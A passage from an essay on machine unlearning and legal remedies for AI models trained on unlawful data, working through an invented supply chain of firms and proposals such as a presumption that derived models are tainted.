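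C could try to unlearn the diaries itself, but the usual methods need a forget set, so A would have to send C the diaries that A had no right to use. A better solution is for A to calculate the correction and send C only the changes to the weights. McKinney and colleagues found that a correction calculated for a base model often still worked on a fine-tuned version. They were considering a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers and can reapply the correction each time, whereas C would have to apply it voluntarily and repeat this after any further training.

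If C instead starts from a version that A has already repaired, C's fine-tuning may undo the repair. C would have no reason to suspect this, since it trained only on insurance letters. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion, C would still be responsible for any personal data in its version. Because fine-tuning open weights is so common, A should test its repaired model after several kinds of fine-tuning before calling it anonymous.

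Distillation can make unlearning harder to reverse. Lee and colleagues trained a model from random weights on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The new model kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. This fits Borkar and colleagues' finding that student models reproduce little of what their teachers memorised.

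Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights only partly before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α made the removal more robust, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent as much computation. In a more realistic test on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, the repaired model scored 4.88 percent lower on a general knowledge benchmark. The researchers suspect they distilled it on too little text.

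The trade-off is less attractive for A than one would expect from those numbers. Much of the method's appeal is that the developer has to label only 0.01 percent of its training data as wanted or unwanted. A already knows which texts are diaries, so it can filter them out with almost no effort and retrain. Distillation would save it at most 40 percent of the computing, without the certainty that retraining provides. The method makes more sense for a developer that cannot find all the unlawful material.

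A's repair does not help E, because E trained its student on answers from the old model. E could not apply A's correction to its own model either, because the two models share no weights. If E's model reproduces a diary entry, E will have to remove it separately.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues object that people use "unlearning" for two different goals: removal, which ends the data's influence on the weights, and suppression, which makes the system less likely to produce certain outputs. A filter on the answers can achieve suppression without changing the model. Most methods for generative models aim at suppression.

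Suppressing information is no substitute for removing it, because the information may still be in the weights. A filter would probably not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove data. An approximate unlearning method that only hides a song would leave OpenAI in breach of the order in the Munich ruling.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues point to an image generator that was trained without any copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw him, because some personal photographs in its training data showed him. They also describe a case that could easily involve A's diarists. If a developer removes everything about one woman and retrains the model, a user who types in her age, address and other details might still get a correct guess about her health, because the model has learned from data about people like her.

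This is a strong objection to treating unlearning as a single remedy, but each technique can still be used where it fits. A diary-keeper who wants her entry erased has a claim to removal, while a publisher mainly worried that a chatbot recites its book may be content with suppression. A could do both by retraining without the diaries and filtering answers that seem to describe a real person's health.

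The law does not always require perfection, and the European Data Protection Board's opinion allows for proportionality. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to destroy a model because one person asks for erasure, and they urge policymakers to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort. An approximate method with good test results might qualify for a single request, but A would struggle to make the same argument about millions of diaries that it took on purpose.

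### "No retroactive cure"

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, make a more basic objection. They assume for the sake of argument that unlearning works perfectly, so that the repaired model's outputs are statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the data. They argue that the developer would still be liable, for these reasons:

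- **The wrong is already complete.** A developer infringes copyright at the moment it copies a work without permission. A thief who returns the goods may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft.
- **The weights may still be a copy.** They are a stable file, and someone with the right tools may be able to recover the work from them even if the chatbot refuses to show it.
- **The developer keeps its head start.** The unlawful data helped it to build a good model sooner and more cheaply. American courts have used injunctions to cancel the head start that a company gained from stolen trade secrets.

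They add that a developer can be liable for breaking a contract or a website's terms even where copyright law allows the copying. The same reasoning applies to A's broken promise to its diarists.

The first argument is correct, but it concerns only liability for the past. A court that finds A liable still has to choose a remedy, and that choice depends heavily on the present state of the model. Utsunomiya and colleagues accept that later measures can reduce the damages. So A could pay for what it did and keep a model that no longer contains the diaries. Anthropic's settlement shows that a payment can be very large even when the developer keeps its models.

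Their premise that unauthorised training is infringement is also disputed in the United States. Judge Alsup held in *Bartz* that Anthropic's training was fair use. Since they wrote, the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* has given them firmer support, at least for models that compete with the works used to train them.

Their second argument holds against approximate unlearning but not against exact unlearning, which retrains the model from scratch without the text. The bilingual model shows that models with different weights can produce identical outputs, so a perfect score on outputs does not prove that a text has been removed. An English court might even accept, by analogy with the memory chip in *Sony v Ball*, that a model stops being an infringing copy once the text has been removed.

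The head start is the hardest point to answer, because even exact unlearning does not take away the months A gained or the customers it won. Neither does deletion, as the Clarifai case showed. A payment based on A's profits would address the head start more directly, as would a ban on selling the model for as long as A would have needed to build it lawfully.

An order's wording can decide the matter regardless of these arguments. Several FTC orders cover any model derived "in whole or in part" from the data. If A repaired its model by adjusting the weights, the model would still be derived from the diaries, and A would have to delete it however well the repair worked. A could keep a model retrained without the diaries. In a sharded system, the order would cover only the sub-model trained on the diaries.

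Utsunomiya and colleagues do allow for a technical fix, but they want developers to plan for it. They say a developer should save its weights often during training. If a source turns out to be unlawful, the developer should go back to the last version saved before the model trained on it, then continue on clean data. This works like the slices in sharded training and has the same limit. If A mixed the diaries evenly through its text, the last clean version is the untrained model and A has to start again, but if A left them until the end, it loses very little training.

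Rolling back would not change C's copy, which comes from the old weights. But C could download A's new model and fine-tune it on the same insurance letters, which would probably cost far less than any attempt to clean its current copy.

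## A proposed rule: presuming that derived models are tainted

The publisher of the medical guide in the invented supply chain could probably prove that Firm A copied its book. Proving a case against E, the distiller, would be much harder, because E knows how it trained its model and the publisher can only study the model's answers. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, want American courts to make firms in E's position prove that their models are clean.

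In an ordinary copyright case, the owner has to show that the defendant could have seen the work and that the defendant's product is substantially similar to it. But a developer could have a model trained on a copyrighted book write new training text, filter out every recognisable passage, train a new model on the rest, and repeat the process with that model. After a few rounds, the product may depend heavily on the book without resembling any page of it. Mukherjee and Chang call this copyright laundering.

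They adapt the fruit of the poisonous tree, the American rule on evidence from unlawful searches, in five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A court finds that a developer trained a model on copyrighted works without permission, and that neither fair use nor any other defence excuses the copying.
2. **Derivation.** The copyright owner produces initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from that model or from one of its descendants.
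3. **Presumption.** The court presumes that the later model is tainted.
4. **Rebuttal.** The later model's developer can escape by proving a clean lineage or by proving that it has purged the taint.
5. **Remedy.** If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy in proportion to the harm.

### When the presumption would start

Few of the disputes over training data so far would meet the rule's narrow trigger. The FTC's deletion orders concern consumer protection rather than copyright. Anthropic settled before any final judgment. Mukherjee and Chang's main example is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which the Third Circuit has upheld since they wrote. But Ross closed its search engine in 2021, so models derived from its own are unlikely to be in use.

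They would also treat a model as tainted if its developer trained it on pirated copies and kept them permanently, and they cite Judge Alsup's ruling in the Anthropic case for this. But Alsup found only the pirated library unlawful, so on his reasoning the publisher would have no tainted model to pursue.

Because a settlement would not trigger the presumption, developers would have a new reason to settle. If A lost in court, every model derived from A's would be presumed tainted, and A's customers would start to leave. A could avoid this by settling even the day before the judgment, so a publisher with a good case could demand a larger settlement. The derived models would then stay on the market.

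A judgment against A may also settle little in a case against C, the fine-tuner. Mukherjee and Chang note that later claimants could rely on the judgment, without proving the infringement again, in new cases against the same developer or a firm legally tied to it. C is neither, and American courts do not normally bind people to the result of a case they took no part in, so C could presumably still argue that A's training was fair use. The publisher might then have to prove its case against A again in every lawsuit against a downstream firm.

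### Derivation and the burden of proof

A model is principally derived from an earlier model if it depends on that model materially, judged by both quantity and importance. The clearest signs are that the developer started from the earlier model's weights, merged them with another model's, or used the earlier model as a teacher in distillation. A model also qualifies if the earlier model generated a material part of its training text. Some large models consist of many sub-models, called experts, and in those the taint could be limited to the experts concerned. Fine-tuning a lawfully trained base model on a company's own licensed documents would not normally taint it.

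Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in the claimant's favor requires the other side to produce some evidence, but the claimant still has the burden of persuading the court. Mukherjee and Chang would shift that burden to the developer. They point to patent law, where a manufacturer sometimes has to prove that it did not use a patented process, because only the manufacturer knows what happens in its factory.

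That comparison also shows the main legal weakness of their proposal. Another section of the Patent Act makes it an infringement to sell a product made by a patented process, so liability depends on how the product was made. American copyright law has no such provision for models. Mukherjee and Chang describe their presumption as a rule of evidence that creates no new claim, yet they would let owners sue over a tainted model that shows no similarity to any work. That looks like a new form of liability, which is normally a matter for Congress. Getty had a statute to rely on when it made a comparable argument in London about how Stable Diffusion was made, but it lost.

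### The rebuttals and the remedies

To prove a clean lineage, a developer would hand over what Mukherjee and Chang call a provenance packet: lists of its training datasets with digital fingerprints, its licences, and a record of which weights each version started from. They compare this process to clean-room engineering, in which programmers write a compatible product without seeing the protected code. Only the opposing party's outside lawyers and experts would see the packet. If it did not settle the matter, a neutral expert could test the model and report the findings without revealing the weights.

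The developer would have to retrain on clean data or show that the model had unlearned the material to prove that it had purged the taint. Independent auditors would have to set their test methods in advance. Most developers would probably have to retrain, because the common unlearning methods are unreliable.

A developer that could do neither would face one of these remedies:

- **A limited injunction**, which stops the use of the affected part of the model until the developer has repaired it.
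- **A head-start injunction**, which bars the model for as long as the developer would have needed to build it lawfully.
- **A royalty**, for continued use, along with damages or a share of past profits. The developer would have to prove how much of its profit came from other sources.
- **Destruction**, for exceptional cases such as deliberate and continuing infringement, or taint that the developer cannot remove.

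The head-start injunction comes from trade secret law. Lemley (2017), in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, explains it with an inventor, Anne, who needs two years to bring a secret product to market. Benjamin steals the secret after one year, so he could start selling a year earlier than if he had waited for the product to come out. A court would therefore keep him off the market for a year or, if he was already selling, might make him pay a royalty instead.

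This remedy suits downstream firms because the length of the ban depends on what each firm gained. A might need six months, the figure OpenAI gave the Munich court, to train a new model. C could fine-tune another base model on its insurance letters in perhaps a few weeks, so its ban would be much shorter even though it used the same tainted weights.

Destruction fits much less well. Mukherjee and Chang rely on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which would be hard to apply to E's student model if it cannot reproduce any of the guide.

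### How each firm would fare

Suppose a court has found that A infringed the publisher's copyright in the medical guide. The broken promise to the diary-keepers would not trigger the rule, because it is not a copyright matter.

| Firm | Would the court presume taint? | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| B, the dataset recipient | No, because B trained on A's data and not on A's model | Defend itself over its own copy of the guide |
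| C, the fine-tuner | Yes, because C started from A's weights | Fine-tune a different base model, or try unlearning with a copy of the guide it has bought |
| D, the API customer | Probably not, because D has no model | Nothing, though it loses its product if the court stops A |
| E, the distiller | Yes, if the publisher can show that E distilled A's model | Retrain on other text |

Neither C nor E could prove a clean lineage, because both built on A's model. The rule would also help the publisher most against C, the firm that is easiest to catch, because C probably names A's model on its own download page. Against E, the publisher would first have to produce evidence of distillation, which is already the hardest part of such a case. E would have to prove its innocence only after that.

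### What the exceptions in criminal procedure would add

Mukherjee and Chang compare a clean lineage to the independent source exception in criminal law. Courts apply that exception to one piece of evidence at a time, but the proposal requires a developer to prove that its model's whole history is independent. If A had pirated one copy of the guide and licensed another, the criminal rule would support some leniency, but C would still have to explain why its weights came from A.

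The proposal compares purging to attenuation, but the two differ in an important way. Wong Sun's confession was admissible because its link to his unlawful arrest had faded, and nobody had to purge anything. Under the proposal, a developer has to retrain its model or use unlearning, and cannot argue instead that the model's link to the infringement has become too weak.

The presumption also does not weaken with distance. Suppose four developers in a row each take 60 percent of their training text from the previous developer's model, starting with A's. Each model is principally derived from the one before it, so the court would presume that the fourth is tainted, even though only about 13 percent (0.6⁴) of its training text traces back to A's model.

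A true attenuation defence would be most useful to E. In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, distilled students inherited very little of what their teachers had memorised. If E could show that its model had inherited nothing from the guide, a court would have little reason to make E retrain it.

Neither rebuttal corresponds to inevitable discovery, the doctrine that lets prosecutors use evidence they would have found anyway. A narrow version of that doctrine would cover a developer that had already agreed to license the same books when it downloaded the pirated copies, but not one that merely could have paid, an excuse that restitution law also rejects. A broader version would let A argue that it would have built almost the same model without the unlawful text. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the text was unlawful.

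### Ten billion tokens out of 15 trillion

Suppose A trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, and 10 billion of them, about 0.07 percent, came from pirated books. The FTC's usual "in whole or in part" wording would still require A to delete the model.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, illustrates how far this "no bad bytes" rule could go. Shakespeare's complete works come to roughly 1.2 million tokens, about 0.000009 percent of the text on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If OpenAI had unlawfully used those works, or even a single 500-word blog post, the rule would condemn the whole model. Anyone with a claim to a tiny part of the training data could then threaten a developer's main product and demand far more than the claim was worth.

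How much A might lose in the example depends heavily on the method. Suppose its model is worth $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that 40 million books contain about 4.8 trillion tokens. At that average length, 10 billion tokens would be about 83,000 books.

| Method | What A would lose |
|---|---|
| Deleting the model | $20 billion |
| A share of its value based on the number of tokens | $13 million |
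| A share of its value if the books account for a tenth of it | $2 billion |
| $3,000 per book, as in the Anthropic settlement | $250 million |

The example supports Wilf-Townsend's objection to automatic deletion, because deletion would cost A 1,500 times its token share. It also shows why a small percentage can mislead. Copying 83,000 books without permission is a serious wrong even if the books would have made up just under 1 percent of a dataset like RedPajama, and a developer shouldn't be able to make the offence less serious by adding more lawful text.

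His proposed balancing test would partly prevent this. Deletion would usually be appropriate if most of the model's value came from the unlawful data, whatever that data's share of the tokens. It could still be appropriate if the data contributed less value but the developer had knowingly broken the law, or the model continued to do harm, for instance by revealing what people had written in their diaries.

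Wilf-Townsend compares the problem to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the intrusion. The comparison helps A very little because A knowingly downloaded the pirated books, but it fits C much better.

Under Mukherjee and Chang's rule, the court considers proportion only when it chooses a remedy. The "principally derived" test measures how much C's model depends on A's model, which is almost entirely, but not how much either model depends on the pirated books. C would therefore face the same presumption whether the unlawful share was 0.07 percent or 70 percent, and would have to pay for lawyers and experts before the court considered proportion. Mukherjee and Chang could solve much of this problem by requiring the owner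 to show at the start that the unlawful works contributed materially to A's model, but this would revive the dispute over valuation that worried Kaminski in Jotwell.

### Lemley's factors

Lemley wrote before generative AI, about lawful products made through an unlawful step. American law treats these products inconsistently. Trade secret law reaches furthest, covering even a product that differs from the secret design because its maker studied that design and knew what to avoid. Under copyright law, courts generally do not stop the sale of a product if its maker copied a work along the way but none of that work remains in the finished product.

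Instead of one rule for everything, he suggests that courts consider three factors:

- **What the defendant added.** The more valuable its own contribution, the less reason there is to hand the product or its profits to the owner.
- **Whether the infringement was deliberate.** Harsher remedies can deter people who choose to infringe, but they cannot easily deter accidents without also deterring legitimate business.
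- **Whether infringement is hard to detect.** If owners discover only some of it, larger remedies make up for the rest. He is cautious here, because an owner who receives little money may simply have had a work of little value.

All three factors favour C, which added its own work, did not know about the guide and probably disclosed which base model it used. The same factors count against a company that deliberately launders a stolen library through several models and hides the records. The proposed presumption treats both companies alike until the remedy stage.

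Mukherjee and Chang reply that the factors do not work for chains of models, because intent is hard to find in largely automated training, detection becomes unlikely after several generations, and nobody can say how much any one input contributed. Measuring contribution is indeed hard for a general-purpose model. Their point about intent is weaker, because people still decide which model to build on and where to get the data. Clarifai's founder, for example, emailed OkCupid to ask for its users' photos. Lemley's approach treats difficulty of detection as a reason to extend remedies, so that point supports their conclusion but does not show that his factors are unworkable.

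### Who would bear the cost

The case for extending remedies to derived models is mostly about deterrence. A company that has to delete only the data keeps the model, which is usually why it wanted the data, and can use that model to help train the next one. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented partly because the fine left Google with an algorithm that the data had improved. He later wrote that companies had come to treat lawbreaking as "the cost of doing business".

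If a company expects to gain $100 million from unlawful data and has a one in four chance of being caught, any penalty below $400 million leaves it better off on average. Few privacy penalties come near the gain, let alone four times the gain. Ordering deletion avoids having to calculate how large the penalty should be.

This argument is strong against A and any firm that A controls, since A could otherwise distil its model, delete the original and keep using the student model. It works only indirectly against unrelated firms. If C could lose its model because of A's conduct, C would ask for proof that A had gathered its data lawfully, and A would lose business if it could not provide it. Mukherjee and Chang hope for this effect, and point out that licensed music streaming grew after the courts stopped the file-sharing service Napster.

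But C can pressure A only if it can find out what A did, and Jewitt and colleagues could not link most of the models they studied to any training dataset. A cautious firm might buy from the largest developers, which can afford to keep records and offer indemnities. Mukherjee and Chang expect certified clean datasets to make compliance cheaper for small developers, though this would help only with models trained after certification began.

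Christina Lee argues that deletion often does little to the wrongdoer and burdens firms elsewhere in the supply chain that did nothing wrong. Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how this could happen. Runway no longer maintained the model by then, so a rule that covered models derived from it would have mainly burdened the people who had fine-tuned it. Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. Otherwise, she wants courts to consider the effects on the whole supply chain and choose from a wider set of remedies. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss several of these, including fine-tuning the model again and training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training items influenced a model.

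### A buyer in good faith

Trade secret law shows how a rule could reach downstream firms while protecting innocent ones. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a firm that buys a stolen secret is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. A good-faith buyer owes nothing for what it did before it had notice.

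After that, the buyer can be liable if it keeps using the secret. But if it had already committed itself, for example by building a factory around the process, a court can let it keep using the secret for a reasonable royalty. The royalty can last no longer than a ban would have.

Mukherjee and Chang borrow the head-start injunction from trade secret law but not this protection. Under their proposal, a court would consider C's innocence only when choosing the remedy or reducing the damages. It would be fairer to presume taint only for what C did after it learned of the judgment against A, and to let C keep its existing model for a royalty while it moved to another base model. A letter like those Rite Aid had to send would then set the date from which C was responsible for its use of the weights.

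Notice would not make every downstream firm liable. Lemley reports that under California case law, a firm does not misuse secret source code merely by running a publicly available program that someone else compiled from it. D is in much the same position because it uses A's finished model and has never seen the training data. A firm that used the secret code to write a new program would probably be liable, and B most resembles that firm because it trains its own models on A's dataset.
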